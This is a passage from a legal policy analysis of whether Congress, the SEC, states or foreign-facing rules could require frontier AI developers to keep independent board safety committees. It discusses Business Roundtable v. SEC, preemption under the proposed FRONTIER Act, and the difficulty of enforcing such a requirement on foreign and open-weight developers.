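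Federal agencies have much less freedom. In 1984 General Motors planned to issue shares with half a vote each, which the New York Stock Exchange's rules did not allow. The exchange then proposed to relax its rules, and in 1988 the SEC responded with a rule that barred exchanges from listing companies that reduced existing shareholders' voting rights, even if the shareholders had agreed.

A federal appeals court struck down the SEC's rule in *The Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Williams, 1990). The SEC had relied on a general power to change exchange rules "in furtherance of the purposes" of the Securities Exchange Act. Judge Williams found that the relevant purpose was mainly to keep shareholders informed, not to decide how much power each should have. The SEC's reading would have let it create a federal company law "by using access to national capital markets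 as its enforcement mechanism". Williams mentioned independent directors and audit committees among the subjects states had traditionally governed.

The court did not question Congress's own authority, and in 2002 Congress gave the SEC the express instruction it had lacked. That instruction covers only audit committees, so the SEC could not rely on it to make exchanges require safety committees. An exchange might propose such a rule itself, but the SEC would have to approve it. In December 2024 another federal appeals court cancelled the SEC's approval of Nasdaq's board diversity rules because it found the rules too remote from the purposes of the Exchange Act.

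The same problem could affect the FRONTIER Act. The bill tells the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, which must cover "internal governance practices". An Under Secretary might read that phrase as permission to require an independent board committee. Developers would reply, as the Business Roundtable did, that Congress does not restructure company boards through general language. They would also be in a stronger position than the Roundtable, because the 1990 court ruled against the agency even though it assumed that it owed some deference to the agency's reading of the statute, and the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024. If Congress wants safety committees, it should require them and specify their powers in the statute.

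### Whether the FRONTIER Act would block a state mandate

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside assessments, and incident reports.

A requirement simply to have a safety committee falls outside all three areas. It involves no disclosure or incident report, and the second area covers assessments by "a person other than its developer", which would not normally include the developer's own directors. A state board mandate would therefore probably survive, subject to the internal affairs doctrine.

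Some details of the mandate could still make it vulnerable to challenge. A state could not require the committee to publish its reasons for approving a risky model, because that would be a disclosure about catastrophic risk. Requiring the committee to hire an outside evaluator would fall into the second area. A rule placing the committee at a parent organisation might too, since a developer could argue that its parent was another "person" whose approval the state had made a condition of release. On that argument, a state law modelled on OpenAI's arrangement would be more vulnerable than one placing the committee at the company itself. The sales rule described above would be more vulnerable still, because it explicitly makes approval a condition of release.

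Developers could also argue that a committee required by state law, with power to stop releases, would interfere with the federal system even if it fell outside the three areas. The bill limits this argument because it preserves laws that apply generally and do not target AI developers. Delaware could therefore require a risk committee at every large company it charters, and the charity law behind OpenAI's terms should be unaffected.

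Anthropic's draft bill treats state law similarly, but Hashim reports that its wording would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. A developer might try to use that wording against a state law that gave a committee the same power. After criticism, Anthropic said the language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

### Developers abroad

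Congress can regulate foreign companies that do business in the United States, but American courts assume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The FRONTIER Act's reference to "foreign commerce" may not be clear enough to cover a model that a company trains in Hangzhou and never formally sells to Americans. A safety committee law should state explicitly that it covers any developer whose model is available in the United States, wherever the developer trained it.

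Enforcement would depend on what the developer has to lose. Mistral might accept a committee to keep its American customers. Congress could require foreign developers to appoint an American representative to receive legal documents, just as the EU's AI Act requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. A Chinese developer with no American assets could ignore a fine. American officials would also struggle to check whether its directors were independent, and Chinese law restricts companies from giving foreign authorities data stored in China without permission.

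Openly published weights are even harder to control. DeepSeek has released its main models for anyone to download, so American companies can run them without a contract with DeepSeek. Congress could require an American cloud company to confirm that a foreign developer has a safety committee before offering the developer's model to customers. That might persuade some foreign developers to form one, but it would not stop individuals from running a copy on their own computers. No American board would have had a say in whether the developer published the model.
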